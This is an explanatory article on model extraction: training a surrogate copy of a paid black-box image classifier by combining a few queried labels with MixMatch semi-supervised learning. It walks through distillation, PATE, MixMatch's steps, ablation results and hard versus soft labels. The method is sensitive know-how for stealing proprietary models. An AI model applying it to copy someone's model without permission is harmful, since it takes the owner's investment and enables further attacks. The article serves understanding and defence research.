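# MixMatch in Model Extraction: Training a Copy of a Black-Box Classifier from Few Queries

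## Copying a classifier through its answers

Model extraction means training a copy of a machine-learning model that one can query but cannot inspect. Someone sends the model inputs, records the outputs, and trains a second model on the pairs. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and Juels used only queries to copy logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks almost perfectly, and they demonstrated the attacks on two commercial services, BigML and Amazon Machine Learning. Copying a deep image classifier can take tens of thousands of queries or more. In *MixMatch* (2019), Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues introduced a training method that learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Some of them soon applied it to extraction to reduce the number of queries needed.

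As a running example, suppose a company has trained a classifier that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, including cat, dog and truck, and sells its answers through a web interface for ten cents each. This classifier is the *victim*, which some papers call the oracle or the target. The copy is the *surrogate*, which other papers call the extracted, stolen or thief model. The attacker is the person training the surrogate, who may be anyone from a competitor to a security researcher.

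The company has good reason to guard its model. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) cites a Google model with 340 million parameters that cost 61,000 dollars in hardware for one training run, and adds that searching for a good design often costs more than the final run. Someone also has to collect and label the training data. An attacker who trains on the victim's answers skips the labelling and gets some benefit from the data collection, design search and training.

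The attacker in the example has *black-box access*, meaning they can only send photographs and read the answers. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences against this kind of copying, lists the model's weights, architecture, training data and intermediate results as hidden from the attacker.

How much each answer reveals depends on the interface. If the company returns only the most likely class, say "cat", the attacker gets a *hard label*. If it returns a probability for every class, say 88% for cat, 12% for dog and under 1% for each of the other eight, the attacker gets a *soft label*. Jagielski and colleagues list two settings in between, where the interface returns the top class with its score or the top few classes with theirs. They also list one that reveals more than a soft label, where the interface returns logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities.

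The *query budget* is the number of inputs that the attacker may have the victim label. At ten cents an answer, labelling 50,000 photographs costs 5,000 dollars and labelling 250 costs 25. A long run of queries also makes the company more likely to notice, as Jagielski and Papernot (2020) point out in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’*. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on extracting image classifiers and sorted their query budgets into four bands, the lowest below 10,000 queries and the highest above a million. They warn that researchers choose these budgets as upper limits, and that an attack may stop improving well before it reaches its limit.

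### Distillation, with and without the owner's help

Training one model on the outputs of another also has a cooperative form, *knowledge distillation*. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to compress a large, slow model (the teacher) into a small one that is cheap to run (the student). They trained the student on the teacher's soft labels, after first making those labels softer. A classifier turns its logits $z_i$ into probabilities $q_i$ with the softmax function, and Hinton and colleagues put a temperature $T$ into it:

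$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax. The photograph above has logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck. If we leave out the other seven classes, the probabilities are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006 at $T=1$, and 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15 at $T=4$. The order stays the same, but at $T=4$ the small probabilities are large enough to influence the student's training. The student trains at the same high temperature as the teacher and goes back to $T=1$ after training.

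The small probabilities are worth this trouble because they carry information about how the teacher generalises. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it will do so far more often than it mistakes a BMW for a carrot. A hard label omits this difference because it gives only the top class.

Their experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, suggest how much information a soft label can hold. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained normally made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They also tried removing every image of the digit 3 from the student's training data. The student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after the researchers raised one parameter, the bias for that class. They chose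 the size of that correction to suit the test set, so the figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. Even without the correction, the student misclassified only 133 of the 1,010 test 3s.

Extraction borrows this framework almost unchanged. *Isolation and Induction* (2023), another paper on defences, describes the victim as the teacher and the surrogate as the student. The temperature formula uses logits, which most interfaces don't return, but the attacker can apply temperature to the returned probabilities instead. At $T=1$ each probability $p_i$ is proportional to $\exp(z_i)$, so $p_i^{1/T}$ is proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$. Raising the returned probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to 1 therefore gives exactly what the teacher would have produced at temperature $T$. Jagielski and colleagues define distillation in this form. It needs the full soft label,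 because a hard label puts all the probability on one class and would come out unchanged.

Extraction differs from ordinary distillation because in distillation one party holds both models. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, distillation researchers commonly assume that whoever trains the student can look inside the teacher and has the original training data. Extraction needs methods that use only the teacher's outputs and start after the teacher has been trained. An owner can also run the teacher on any number of images, paying only for the computing. The attacker in the example gets only the form of answer the company sells, and pays for each one.

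Another difference is that an attacker with unlabelled photographs has no true labels, so the victim's errors become errors in the surrogate's training data. Hinton and colleagues got better results when they also trained the student on the true labels, at a low weight, because a small student cannot match the soft labels exactly and it helps if it errs towards the right answer.

### Unlabelled images as a substitute for queries

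*Semi-supervised learning* is training on a small labelled set together with a larger unlabelled one. Researchers developed it because labels are usually the expensive part of a dataset. Berthelot and colleagues give the example of medicine, where one label may require costly machinery and the judgement of several experts, while unlabelled data is much easier to get.

For an attacker too, labels are harder to get than images, because each label requires a query. Jagielski and Papernot argue that someone who wants to steal a classifier for use will probably already have plenty of unlabelled inputs, since the point of the theft is to avoid querying the classifier on all of them. In the running example, the attacker might hold 50,000 photographs and query the classifier on 250. Conventional training would use only those 250. A semi-supervised method also trains on the other 49,750, which make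 up the *unlabelled pool*.

Many semi-supervised methods learn from unlabelled images by relying on an assumption that Berthelot and colleagues spell out: the boundary between two classes should not run through a region where the data is dense. Photographs of cats tend to resemble other photographs of cats more than they resemble trucks, at least in the features that a trained network computes. A handful of labelled cats and trucks is consistent with many possible boundaries. The unlabelled photographs show where the dense regions lie, which rules out most boundaries that would cut through one. MixMatch uses the surrogate's own predictions to guess a label for each unlabelled image, then trains the surrogate on the guesses. The assumption helps much less if classes overlap heavily or if the unlabelled images come from a very different source.

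Semi-supervised learning is one of two obvious ways to reduce the number of labels an attacker needs. The other is active learning, in which the attacker selects which images to query, for instance only those where the surrogate is most uncertain. According to Jagielski and colleagues, earlier work on extraction had concentrated on active learning. They regard the two as complementary, because an attacker could choose the best images to query and still train on the rest.

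All of this assumes that the attacker can get real photographs of roughly the kind the victim was built to classify. Jagielski and colleagues state this assumption and call it a natural one for an attacker bent on theft. In their largest experiment, the victim had been trained on a billion Instagram images, and the attacker used the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, a public research dataset, without their labels. A real attacker could plausibly do the same. Their MixMatch experiments gave the attacker a greater advantage, because the unlabelled pool was the victim's own training set with the labels removed, which few outsiders would have.

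*Isolation and Induction* argues that extraction is generally inevitable if the attacker's queries come from a distribution close to the one the victim serves and the query budget is large enough, since the victim has to give good answers to its honest customers on the same kind of input. In practice, the paper argues, attackers know too little to match that distribution closely and have limited money for queries. Semi-supervised learning reduces the number of queries an attacker needs, but it doesn't help the attacker match the distribution. It arguably makes a mismatch more harmful, because the attacker now depends on the unlabelled pool as well as on the queries.

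### Theft and reconnaissance

How good a copy is depends on why the attacker wants it, and Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives. In *theft*, the attacker wants a working classifier without paying for it. In *reconnaissance*, the attacker uses the copy to prepare attacks on the victim. For example, the attacker can study the copy's parameters to find small changes to a photograph that cause a wrong answer, then try the altered photograph on the victim. The attacker can also use the copy for membership inference, which means trying to work out whether a particular record was in the victim's training data.

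Each motive has its own measure:

- *Accuracy* is the share of test inputs on which a model gives the true class.
- *Test fidelity* is the share of test inputs on which surrogate and victim name the same class, right or wrong.

An attacker who wants to steal the classifier cares about accuracy and would welcome a surrogate more accurate than the victim. An attacker doing reconnaissance cares more about fidelity, because the surrogate should also reproduce the victim's mistakes. These aims conflict whenever the victim is wrong. If the company's classifier labels a photograph of a dog "cat", for example, a surrogate that answers "dog" is more accurate but less faithful than one that answers "cat".

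The strictest form of fidelity is what Jagielski and colleagues call functionally equivalent extraction, in which the surrogate gives the same output as the victim on every possible input, including images that do not resemble anything real. They do not require identical weights, because many different sets of weights give the same outputs and queries cannot distinguish them. In the common type of network they study, for example, multiplying the weights and bias going into a neuron by a positive constant and dividing the weights coming out by the same constant leaves every output unchanged.

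Semi-supervised extraction is mainly a method for model theft. Jagielski and colleagues present it as a way to reach a given accuracy with fewer queries, and they also report fidelity. For equivalence, they use a different technique that computes a small network's weights directly from its outputs.

### An origin in private learning

Researchers first used MixMatch to train a student on a teacher's answers in work on privacy, where the teacher's owner wanted the student trained. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) proposed PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), a scheme for releasing a useful model without exposing the sensitive records behind it. The owner splits the records into separate parts and trains one teacher on each. To label a public image, the teachers vote, the owner adds random noise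 to the vote counts, and the student receives only the winning class. The owner then publishes the student and keeps the teachers private.

Every answer leaks a little about the private records, so the student has to learn from few answers. The leak is usually measured by $\varepsilon$, the *privacy loss* in the theory of differential privacy. Adding or removing one training record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance for failure, so a lower $\varepsilon$ is better. Privacy limits the number of answers here, while money limits it for the attacker, but both have to learn from few answers and plenty of unlabelled images. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) notes the similarity to model stealing.

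The test case was SVHN, a set of photographs of house-number digits. In the 2016 version, the student had 10,000 images. It reached 82.7% accuracy when the teachers labelled 500 of them, and 90.7%, at a privacy loss of 8.19, when they labelled 1,000. The 2018 version withheld answers when the teachers disagreed too much. Its student reached 91.6% from 3,098 answered queries, at a privacy loss of 4.96.

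Berthelot and colleagues then trained the student with MixMatch. It reached 95.21% accuracy at a privacy loss of $\varepsilon = 0.97$, using 10,000 labelled and unlabelled examples in total. The bound $e^{\varepsilon}$ fell from about 143 to about 2.6.

The improvement in privacy is large, but the accuracies are not directly comparable. In the 2018 paper, the network reached 92.8% accuracy when trained on all the private data with no privacy protection, and the MixMatch student beat even that. Berthelot and colleagues' standard network is stronger, with an error rate of only 2.59% on SVHN when it has every label, so part of the gain probably comes from the network. Berthelot and colleagues also attribute the earlier result to virtual adversarial training, whereas the 2018 paper reports a different semi-supervised method, based on generative adversarial networks, for its SVHN student.

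Even with those reservations, the experiment showed that a MixMatch student could learn a ten-class image task well from few teacher answers. David Berthelot, Nicholas Carlini and Nicolas Papernot, who had co-written MixMatch, later wrote the extraction paper with Matthew Jagielski and Alex Kurakin. In that paper, the teacher is the victim, the model an attacker tries to copy.

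## How MixMatch processes one batch

A neural network learns in many steps. In each step, the training program takes a small group of images (a *batch*), has the network predict their classes, and computes a *loss*, a number that grows as the predictions get further from the labels. It then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. MixMatch only requires changing what goes into the batch and how the program computes the loss.

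Each batch starts with $B$ labelled images and $B$ unlabelled ones. In the running example, the labelled images come from the 250 that the attacker has sent to the victim, and the unlabelled ones come from the pool of 49,750. Berthelot and colleagues set $B = 64$ in the example run published with their code. That run uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, much like the attacker's. With $B = 64$, each labelled image appears about once every four batches and each unlabelled image about once every 780.

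Suppose there are only three classes: cat, dog and truck, in that order. A hard label of "dog" is then $(0, 1, 0)$.

### From two predictions to one guessed label

The program first alters every image at random in ways that should leave its class unchanged, which is called *data augmentation*. For photographs, MixMatch uses small shifts and left-to-right flips. In *ReMixMatch*, the follow-up to MixMatch, Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues (2019) note that they shifted the SVHN house numbers but did not flip them, presumably because a mirrored digit may no longer be a digit.

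Each labelled image $x_b$ gets one altered version, $\hat{x}_b$, and keeps its label $p_b$. Each unlabelled image $u_b$ gets $K$ altered versions, $\hat{u}_{b,1}$ to $\hat{u}_{b,K}$. The surrogate, whose parameters are $\theta$, predicts a class distribution for each of them, and the program takes the average:

$$\bar{q}_b = \frac{p_{\text{model}}(y \mid \hat{u}_{b,1}; \theta) + \cdots + p_{\text{model}}(y \mid \hat{u}_{b,K}; \theta)}{K}$$

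Berthelot and colleagues use $K = 2$ in all their main experiments. Suppose the unlabelled photograph shows an animal half hidden behind a sofa. The surrogate predicts $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ for one altered version and $(0.5, 0.2, 0.3)$ for the other, so the average is $(0.55, 0.25, 0.20)$. The two versions differ only by a shift or a flip, but the predicted probability of "truck" is 0.1 for one and 0.3 for the other. Averaging removes some of that noise.

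Both versions will later get the same guessed label as their target, so the surrogate learns to answer alike for both. Researchers call this *consistency regularisation*. Some earlier methods added the squared difference between two such predictions to the loss:

$$\left\| p_{\text{model}}(y \mid \text{Augment}(u); \theta) - p_{\text{model}}(y \mid \text{Augment}(u); \theta) \right\|_2^2$$

The two terms differ because each uses its own random alteration. MixMatch has no separate consistency term and relies on the shared target instead. Either form of consistency makes sense if sparsely populated regions separate the classes, because a small change to an image is then unlikely to move it into another class (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020, *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*).

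The average is useful only if the alterations are mild. When Berthelot and colleagues replaced the shifts and flips with AutoAugment, a learned set of much stronger distortions, training did not converge. They suspect that predictions for heavily distorted versions differ too much for their average to be a meaningful target. ReMixMatch instead uses the guess from one mildly altered version as the target for several strongly altered ones.

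### Sharpening the guess

The program then sharpens the average. With $C$ classes, the guessed label $q_b$ has the entries

$$q_{b,i} = \text{Sharpen}(\bar{q}_b, T)_i = \frac{\bar{q}_{b,i}^{\,1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} \bar{q}_{b,j}^{\,1/T}}$$

This is the temperature formula from knowledge distillation, but with a temperature below 1, which makes small probabilities smaller instead of larger. At the default $T = 0.5$ the exponent is 2, so the program squares each probability and rescales. The squares of $(0.55, 0.25, 0.20)$ are 0.3025, 0.0625 and 0.04, which sum to 0.405, and dividing by that sum gives a guessed label of about $(0.747, 0.154, 0.099)$. Sharpening raises the ratio of cat to dog from 2.2 to 4.84, but it never changes which class is most likely. As $T$ approaches 0, the result approaches a hard label.

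MixMatch makes the guess more confident than the surrogate was, based on the assumption from semi-supervised learning that class boundaries avoid dense regions of data. A classifier's predictions are divided near a boundary and become confident further away. The surrogate can therefore best match confident targets for unlabelled images by keeping its boundaries away from those images, in regions where there are few of them.

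Consistency alone would not have this effect. A surrogate that output $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$ for every unlabelled image would be perfectly consistent but would have learned nothing from the pool. Sharpening would leave that output unchanged, but if one class were even slightly more probable than the others, sharpening would raise its probability further.

The assumption constrains where the boundaries run but not which class lies on which side. A surrogate that swapped the labels for cats and dogs could be equally confident and have its boundary in the same sparse region, so only the victim's outputs can rule out the swap.

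### Mixing images and labels

The program now has two collections, $\hat{\mathcal{X}}$ with the altered labelled images and their labels, and $\hat{\mathcal{U}}$ with all the altered unlabelled images and their guessed labels. It copies both into one list and shuffles it:

$$\mathcal{W} = \text{Shuffle}(\text{Concat}(\hat{\mathcal{X}}, \hat{\mathcal{U}}))$$

With $B = 64$ and $K = 2$, the list $\mathcal{W}$ has 64 labelled and 128 unlabelled entries. The program mixes each labelled image with one of the first 64 entries of $\mathcal{W}$ and each unlabelled image with one of the remaining 128. Every entry serves as a partner once, and on average one partner in three has a label from the victim.

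The mixing method is MixUp, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, had introduced for ordinary supervised training. For an image $x_1$ with label $p_1$ and a partner $x_2$ with label $p_2$, MixMatch computes

$$\lambda \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha), \qquad \lambda' = \max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$$

$$x' = \lambda' x_1 + (1-\lambda')x_2, \qquad p' = \lambda' p_1 + (1-\lambda')p_2$$

The first line draws a random weight between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution. At $\alpha = 1$, all weights are equally likely. A smaller $\alpha$ makes weights near 0 and 1 more likely, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 the mixing disappears. MixMatch usually uses $\alpha = 0.75$, which gives an average $\lambda'$ of about 0.78.

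Suppose the program mixes the half-hidden animal at $\lambda' = 0.8$ with a labelled photograph of a dog. Every pixel of the new image is 80% of one photograph and 20% of the other, as in a double exposure. The target is

$$0.8 \times (0.747, 0.154, 0.099) + 0.2 \times (0, 1, 0) \approx (0.598, 0.323, 0.079)$$

Ordinary MixUp uses $\lambda$ directly, without the maximum. MixMatch takes the maximum to keep each mixed image closer to the original it replaces, because it applies one loss to the labelled part of the batch and another to the unlabelled part. Without the maximum, at $\lambda = 0.2$, the mixed image would be 80% labelled dog but still receive the loss for unlabelled images. A mostly unlabelled image, with a mostly guessed label, could also receive the loss meant for the victim's answers.

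Zhang and colleagues mix examples to teach a network to change its predictions linearly from one training example to the next. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 with MixUp and another without it, then tested both on blends of two training images. The network trained with MixUp less often predicted a class that belonged to neither image. They also found that mixing only images of the same class did not bring the improvement.

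MixUp also works against the overconfidence that sharpening could cause. In the example, sharpening raised the top probability from 0.55 to 0.747, and mixing lowered it to 0.598 for the blended image.

### Two losses and a weight

Call the mixed labelled images $\mathcal{X}'$ and the mixed unlabelled images $\mathcal{U}'$. For $\mathcal{X}'$ the loss is the cross-entropy $H$, the standard loss for classifiers:

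$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{X}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}'|}\sum_{(x,p) \in \mathcal{X}'} H\big(p,\, p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x; \theta)\big), \qquad H(p, r) = -\sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i \ln r_i$$

For $\mathcal{U}'$ it is the squared error, averaged over images and classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{U}} = \frac{1}{C\,|\mathcal{U}'|}\sum_{(u,q) \in \mathcal{U}'} \big\| q - p_{\text{model}}(y \mid u; \theta)\big\|_2^2$$

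The program adds them with a weight $\lambda_{\mathcal{U}}$ on the unlabelled part:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{X}} + \lambda_{\mathcal{U}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{U}}$$

Suppose the surrogate predicts $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ for the blended image, whose target was $(0.598, 0.323, 0.079)$. The differences are about 0.098, 0.023 and $-0.121$. Their squares sum to about 0.0248, and dividing by the three classes gives a loss of about 0.0083. Multiplying by the CIFAR-10 weight of 75 gives about 0.62.

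The labelled dog also gets a partner. If that partner is a version of the half-hidden animal, again at $\lambda' = 0.8$, the dog's target is about $(0.149, 0.831, 0.020)$. For a prediction of $(0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$, the cross-entropy is about 0.58. If these two images stand for the whole batch, the total loss is about 1.20. The weight of 75 is less extreme than it looks, because the squared error between two probability distributions is usually small. The two parts of the loss are similar in size, but this does not mean they have equal influence, because the cross-entropy cannot fall below about 0.52 with this mixed target, whereas the squared error can fall to zero.

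Berthelot and colleagues chose squared error for the unlabelled images, whose guessed labels are often wrong, because it is bounded and less sensitive to incorrect predictions. The squared distance between two distributions is at most 2, so no image can contribute more than $2/C$ before weighting, which is about 0.67 with three classes and 0.2 with ten. Cross-entropy has no upper limit. If the target is wholly "cat", lowering the surrogate's probability for cat from 0.001 to one in a million raises the cross-entropy from 6.9 to 13.8 but hardly changes the squared error.

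The parameter updates behave similarly. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the surrogate's logits equals the difference between prediction and target, so it stays large when the surrogate confidently contradicts a guessed label. Under squared error, the gradient shrinks to almost zero as the surrogate becomes certain. Guessed labels then barely change confident predictions, which limits the damage from wrong guesses but also means that correct guesses do little to fix confident mistakes.

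The experimental support for squared error is mixed. In *Mean teachers are better role models*, Tarvainen and Valpola (2017) tested a range of losses between squared error and KL divergence, which is closely related to cross-entropy, on SVHN with 250 labels, and squared error did best. They suggest that networks tend to be overconfident and that squared error reduces the effect of this overconfidence in the guesses, but they did not test this explanation.

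In ReMixMatch, Berthelot and colleagues compared two losses on the unlabelled images, using one set of 250 CIFAR-10 labels. The error rate was 5.94% with cross-entropy and 17.28% with squared error. Their targets came from mildly altered images and were probably more reliable than MixMatch's averages. The weight may also explain part of the gap, because squared error would have very little influence at their default of $\lambda_{\mathcal{U}} = 1.5$, and they mention no other value for this test.

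### Why the guesses stay fixed

The surrogate's parameters affect the unlabelled loss through both the prediction for the mixed image and the guessed label. MixMatch treats each guessed label $q_b$ as a constant when updating the parameters, so no gradient passes through it. Otherwise, the surrogate could lower its loss by making its guesses resemble whatever it currently predicts for mixed images, and the guesses would be less useful as targets.

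Berthelot and colleagues describe this as standard practice and do not argue for it further, but not every earlier method did it. According to Tarvainen and Valpola, the Π-model, a consistency method, let the adjustment flow through both predictions. Their own method, Mean Teacher, kept the target fixed and computed it using a running average of the network's past parameters. On SVHN with 250 labels, Mean Teacher had an error of 4.35% and the Π-model 9.69%. Because Mean Teacher made both changes at once, we cannot tell from these results how much the fixed target contributed.

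### Default settings

Berthelot and colleagues kept $T = 0.5$ and $K = 2$ throughout and changed only $\alpha$ and $\lambda_{\mathcal{U}}$ between datasets. They recommend $\alpha = 0.75$ and $\lambda_{\mathcal{U}} = 100$ as starting points. The weights they settled on were:

| Dataset | $\lambda_{\mathcal{U}}$ |
|---|---|
| STL-10 (ten classes of larger photographs) | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, with 100 classes) | 150 |
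| SVHN, with or without its extra training images | 250 |

The experiments with the extra SVHN images also used a lower $\alpha$ of 0.25. Early in training, the program gradually raises the weight $\lambda_{\mathcal{U}}$ to its full value.

Choosing these numbers can be expensive for an attacker. Berthelot and colleagues used 5,000 labelled examples to select their settings, twenty times as many as the 250 labels in their smallest experiments. An attacker who tuned the surrogate this way would need 5,000 more labels, which would cost 500 dollars in the running example. The attacker could instead use published values, but these may not suit the new data.

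### When the early guesses are wrong

Suppose the animal behind the sofa is really a dog. The surrogate's average prediction gave "cat" 55%, and sharpening raised that to 75%. If the surrogate learned this target exactly, the next round of sharpening would raise "cat" to 94%, and one more round would raise it to 99.8%. Real training is much slower, and thousands of other images affect the same parameters, but an uncorrected mistake tends to grow in this way.

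This is usually called *confirmation bias*. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) describe a network that grows more confident in its errors and becomes harder to correct. Consistency regularisation can make this worse, as *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning* (2023) points out. In the sofa example, the surrogate would learn to label every shifted and flipped version of the dog as "cat".

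Errors early in training do the most harm. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports an experiment in which training beyond 25 iterations corrected the wrong guesses only slightly. The paper also found that better guesses at the start improved the final result, and that confirmation bias was more severe with fewer labels. The attacker with 250 answers is therefore more exposed to this bias than one with 4,000.

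MixMatch reduces the risk partly by including so many labelled images in each batch. Arazo and colleagues measured how much this can matter, using a simpler method that trains a network directly on its own predictions. They drew batches of 100 from CIFAR-10 with 500 labels, so a batch contained about one labelled image on average. They then added MixUp, a minimum of 16 labelled images per batch, or both. The error rates on held-out images were:

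| Method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Own predictions as labels | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| with at least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| with MixUp | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| with both | 13.68% | 6.90% |

With 500 labels, each measure helped a great deal, and combining them cut the error by almost three quarters. MixMatch already includes both, because half the original images in every batch are labelled.

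MixUp helps because it makes wrong labels harder to memorise. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. A network trained in the ordinary way memorised almost all the false labels and had a test error of 44.6%. With MixUp, the network reproduced only about 14% of the false labels, and the test error was 12.7%.

MixMatch probably gets less protection than those figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha = 32$ in that test, which mixes most pairs almost half and half, whereas MixMatch usually sets it to 0.75. Random errors are also easier to resist than a surrogate's own, because a surrogate that mistakes dogs for cats tends to do so for dogs that look a certain way, and a network can learn that pattern as easily as a true one. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019) reports that MixUp becomes less effective when both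 images in a pair have wrong labels, which happens often if most labels are wrong. In MixMatch, about a third of the partners have labels from the victim, so even a surrogate that guesses badly trains on many pairs with at least one of the victim's labels.

### What each part contributes

Berthelot and colleagues tested the parts of MixMatch with an *ablation study*, in which one removes or changes a component and measures how the result suffers. They did this on CIFAR-10 with 250 and with 4,000 labels. These were the error rates:

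| Version | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Full MixMatch ($K = 2$) | 11.80% | 6.00% |
| One altered version per unlabelled image ($K = 1$) | 17.09% | 8.06% |
| Three altered versions ($K = 3$) | 11.55% | 6.23% |
| Four altered versions ($K = 4$) | 12.45% | 5.88% |
| No sharpening ($T = 1$) | 27.83% | 10.59% |
| No MixUp | 39.11% | 10.97% |
| MixUp among labelled images only | 32.16% | 9.22% |
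| MixUp among unlabelled images only | 12.35% | 6.83% |
| MixUp within each group, never across | 12.26% | 6.50% |

The table gives no margins of error. In the main experiments, which used five different sets of 250 labels, full MixMatch averaged 11.08% error with a spread of 0.87 points, so differences of less than about a point at 250 labels may be due to chance. The differences between using two, three and four altered versions are that small, and each further version takes more computation, so $K = 2$ is a reasonable default.

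Using only one altered version clearly hurts performance. It removes the averaging, and it also removes the direct pressure for consistency, because that version's target now comes from its own prediction. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

MixUp matters most at 250 labels, and nearly all the benefit comes from mixing unlabelled images. The error is 32.16% when only labelled images are mixed and 12.35% when only unlabelled images are, which is close to the full method. This fits the evidence on wrong labels, since the unlabelled images have unreliable targets. Mixing across the two groups, which is why MixMatch needs the maximum in its formula, improved the result by only about half a point at either number of labels, and at 250 labels that difference is too small to be sure of.

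Every part matters less with 4,000 labels than with 250. Removing MixUp adds 27.3 points of error at 250 labels but 5.0 at 4,000. Removing sharpening adds 16.0 and 4.6 points, and removing the second altered version adds 5.3 and 2.1.

One reason is that the surrogate's guesses are more accurate from the start. Arazo and colleagues trained a network on only the labelled CIFAR-10 images. It got 43.64% of the test images wrong with 500 labels and 19.26% with 4,000. A surrogate with 4,000 labels therefore has fewer mistakes to reinforce and depends less on the components that limit the damage. It also has about 400 labelled images per class instead of 25, so it has to work out the class from guesses in fewer dense regions.

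There is also less room for improvement at 4,000 labels. Berthelot and colleagues' network has an error of just over 4% when trained on all 50,000 true labels, and full MixMatch comes within two points of that with 4,000. The parts still matter in relative terms, since removing MixUp multiplies the error by 3.3 at 250 labels and by 1.8 at 4,000.

The gap between Arazo and colleagues' own method and MixMatch also narrows as the number of labels grows. Their method uses MixUp and a minimum number of labelled images per batch, but it does not sharpen predictions or average them over several altered versions of an image. It uses a separate loss term to encourage confident predictions. On the same type of network, the method's error with 250 labels was 24.81%, compared with 11.08% for MixMatch. With 4,000 labels, the errors were 6.28% and 6.24%.

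## The victim's answers as training labels

To extract a model, the attacker runs MixMatch unchanged but uses the victim's answers, right or wrong, as labels for the labelled set, instead of the true labels that Berthelot and colleagues used.

### One queried image and one unqueried image

Suppose the attacker sends the victim a photograph of a curled-up dog, and the victim answers "cat". The photograph joins the labelled set with the label $(1, 0, 0)$, in the order cat, dog, truck, whereas a human annotator would have given it $(0, 1, 0)$. Training shifts or flips the photograph differently each time it is used, but the label stays the same. MixMatch averages and sharpens only guessed labels, so training cannot correct this one. The surrogate learns to classify this dog as a cat, and probably some similar dogs too.

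The attacker never sends the victim the photograph of the animal half hidden behind a sofa. Its label is a guess that the program works out from the surrogate's own predictions each time the photograph comes up. In the earlier example the guess was $(0.747, 0.154, 0.099)$, which favours "cat". If the victim would answer "dog" with near certainty but the surrogate keeps guessing "cat", nothing in the training reveals the disagreement, because the program has no answer from the victim to compare with the guess. The victim's answers affect this photograph only indirectly, through the parameters that produce the guess and through the photograph's MixUp partners, about a third of which have a label from the victim.

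In ordinary distillation, the teacher labels every training image. Write $f(x)$ for the victim's answer on image $x$ and $s_\theta(x)$ for the surrogate's prediction. If we leave out temperature, random alterations and mixing, distillation on $N$ images minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H\big(f(x_n),\, s_\theta(x_n)\big)$$

whereas MixMatch extraction with $m$ queries minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{n=1}^{m} H\big(f(x_n),\, s_\theta(x_n)\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_{\mathcal{U}}}{C\,(N-m)}\sum_{n=m+1}^{N} \big\| q_n - s_\theta(x_n) \big\|_2^2$$

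Here $q_n$ is the guessed label for image $n$. The victim $f$ appears only in the first sum. In the running example $m = 250$ and $N = 50{,}000$, so the victim labels 0.5% of the images. Its answers affect training more than that share suggests, because half the original images in every batch come from the 250 it labeled. Distillation would require the victim to label all 50,000.

Jagielski and colleagues also ran extraction in the distillation form, and in their ImageNet experiment they first queried the victim on every training image. A victim's answers can be better training labels than human ones. With a tenth of ImageNet and their larger network, the surrogate's top five guesses included the true class for 84.81% of test images when it trained on the victim's labels, and for 83.50% when it trained on ImageNet's own. The victim had learned from a billion other images and returned probabilities,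 and the comparison does not separate the effects of these two advantages.

In their MixMatch experiments, the victim had no such advantage over the human annotators. Their CIFAR-10 victim classified 95.75% of the test images correctly, so it would get about 11 of 250 answers wrong on images it had never seen. It probably made fewer errors than that, because the attacker's images came from the victim's own training set, and a network usually classifies nearly all of its training images correctly. The victim's labels would then have been almost the same as human annotators' labels. Consistent with this, the surrogate reached 87.98% accuracy with 250 answers from the victim, about a point below the average Berthelot and colleagues got with 250 true labels.

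### Hard and soft labels

MixMatch works with either kind of answer. The label $p_b$ of a queried image can be any distribution over the classes, MixUp can average any two distributions, and the cross-entropy can use the average as a target.

The difference is greatest when the victim is unsure. Suppose its full answer for the dog on the cushion is $(0.55, 0.40, 0.05)$ and the surrogate currently predicts $(0.3, 0.6, 0.1)$. Without mixing, the gradient (prediction minus target) is $(-0.7, 0.6, 0.1)$ with the hard label "cat" and $(-0.25, 0.2, 0.05)$ with the soft label. The hard label pushes the surrogate towards "cat" almost three times as strongly, and keeps pushing until the surrogate gives "cat" 100%. With the soft label, the push ends at 55%. A surrogate trained on the soft label therefore learns that the victim was close to answering "dog", which helps it place the boundary between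 the two classes where the victim has it.

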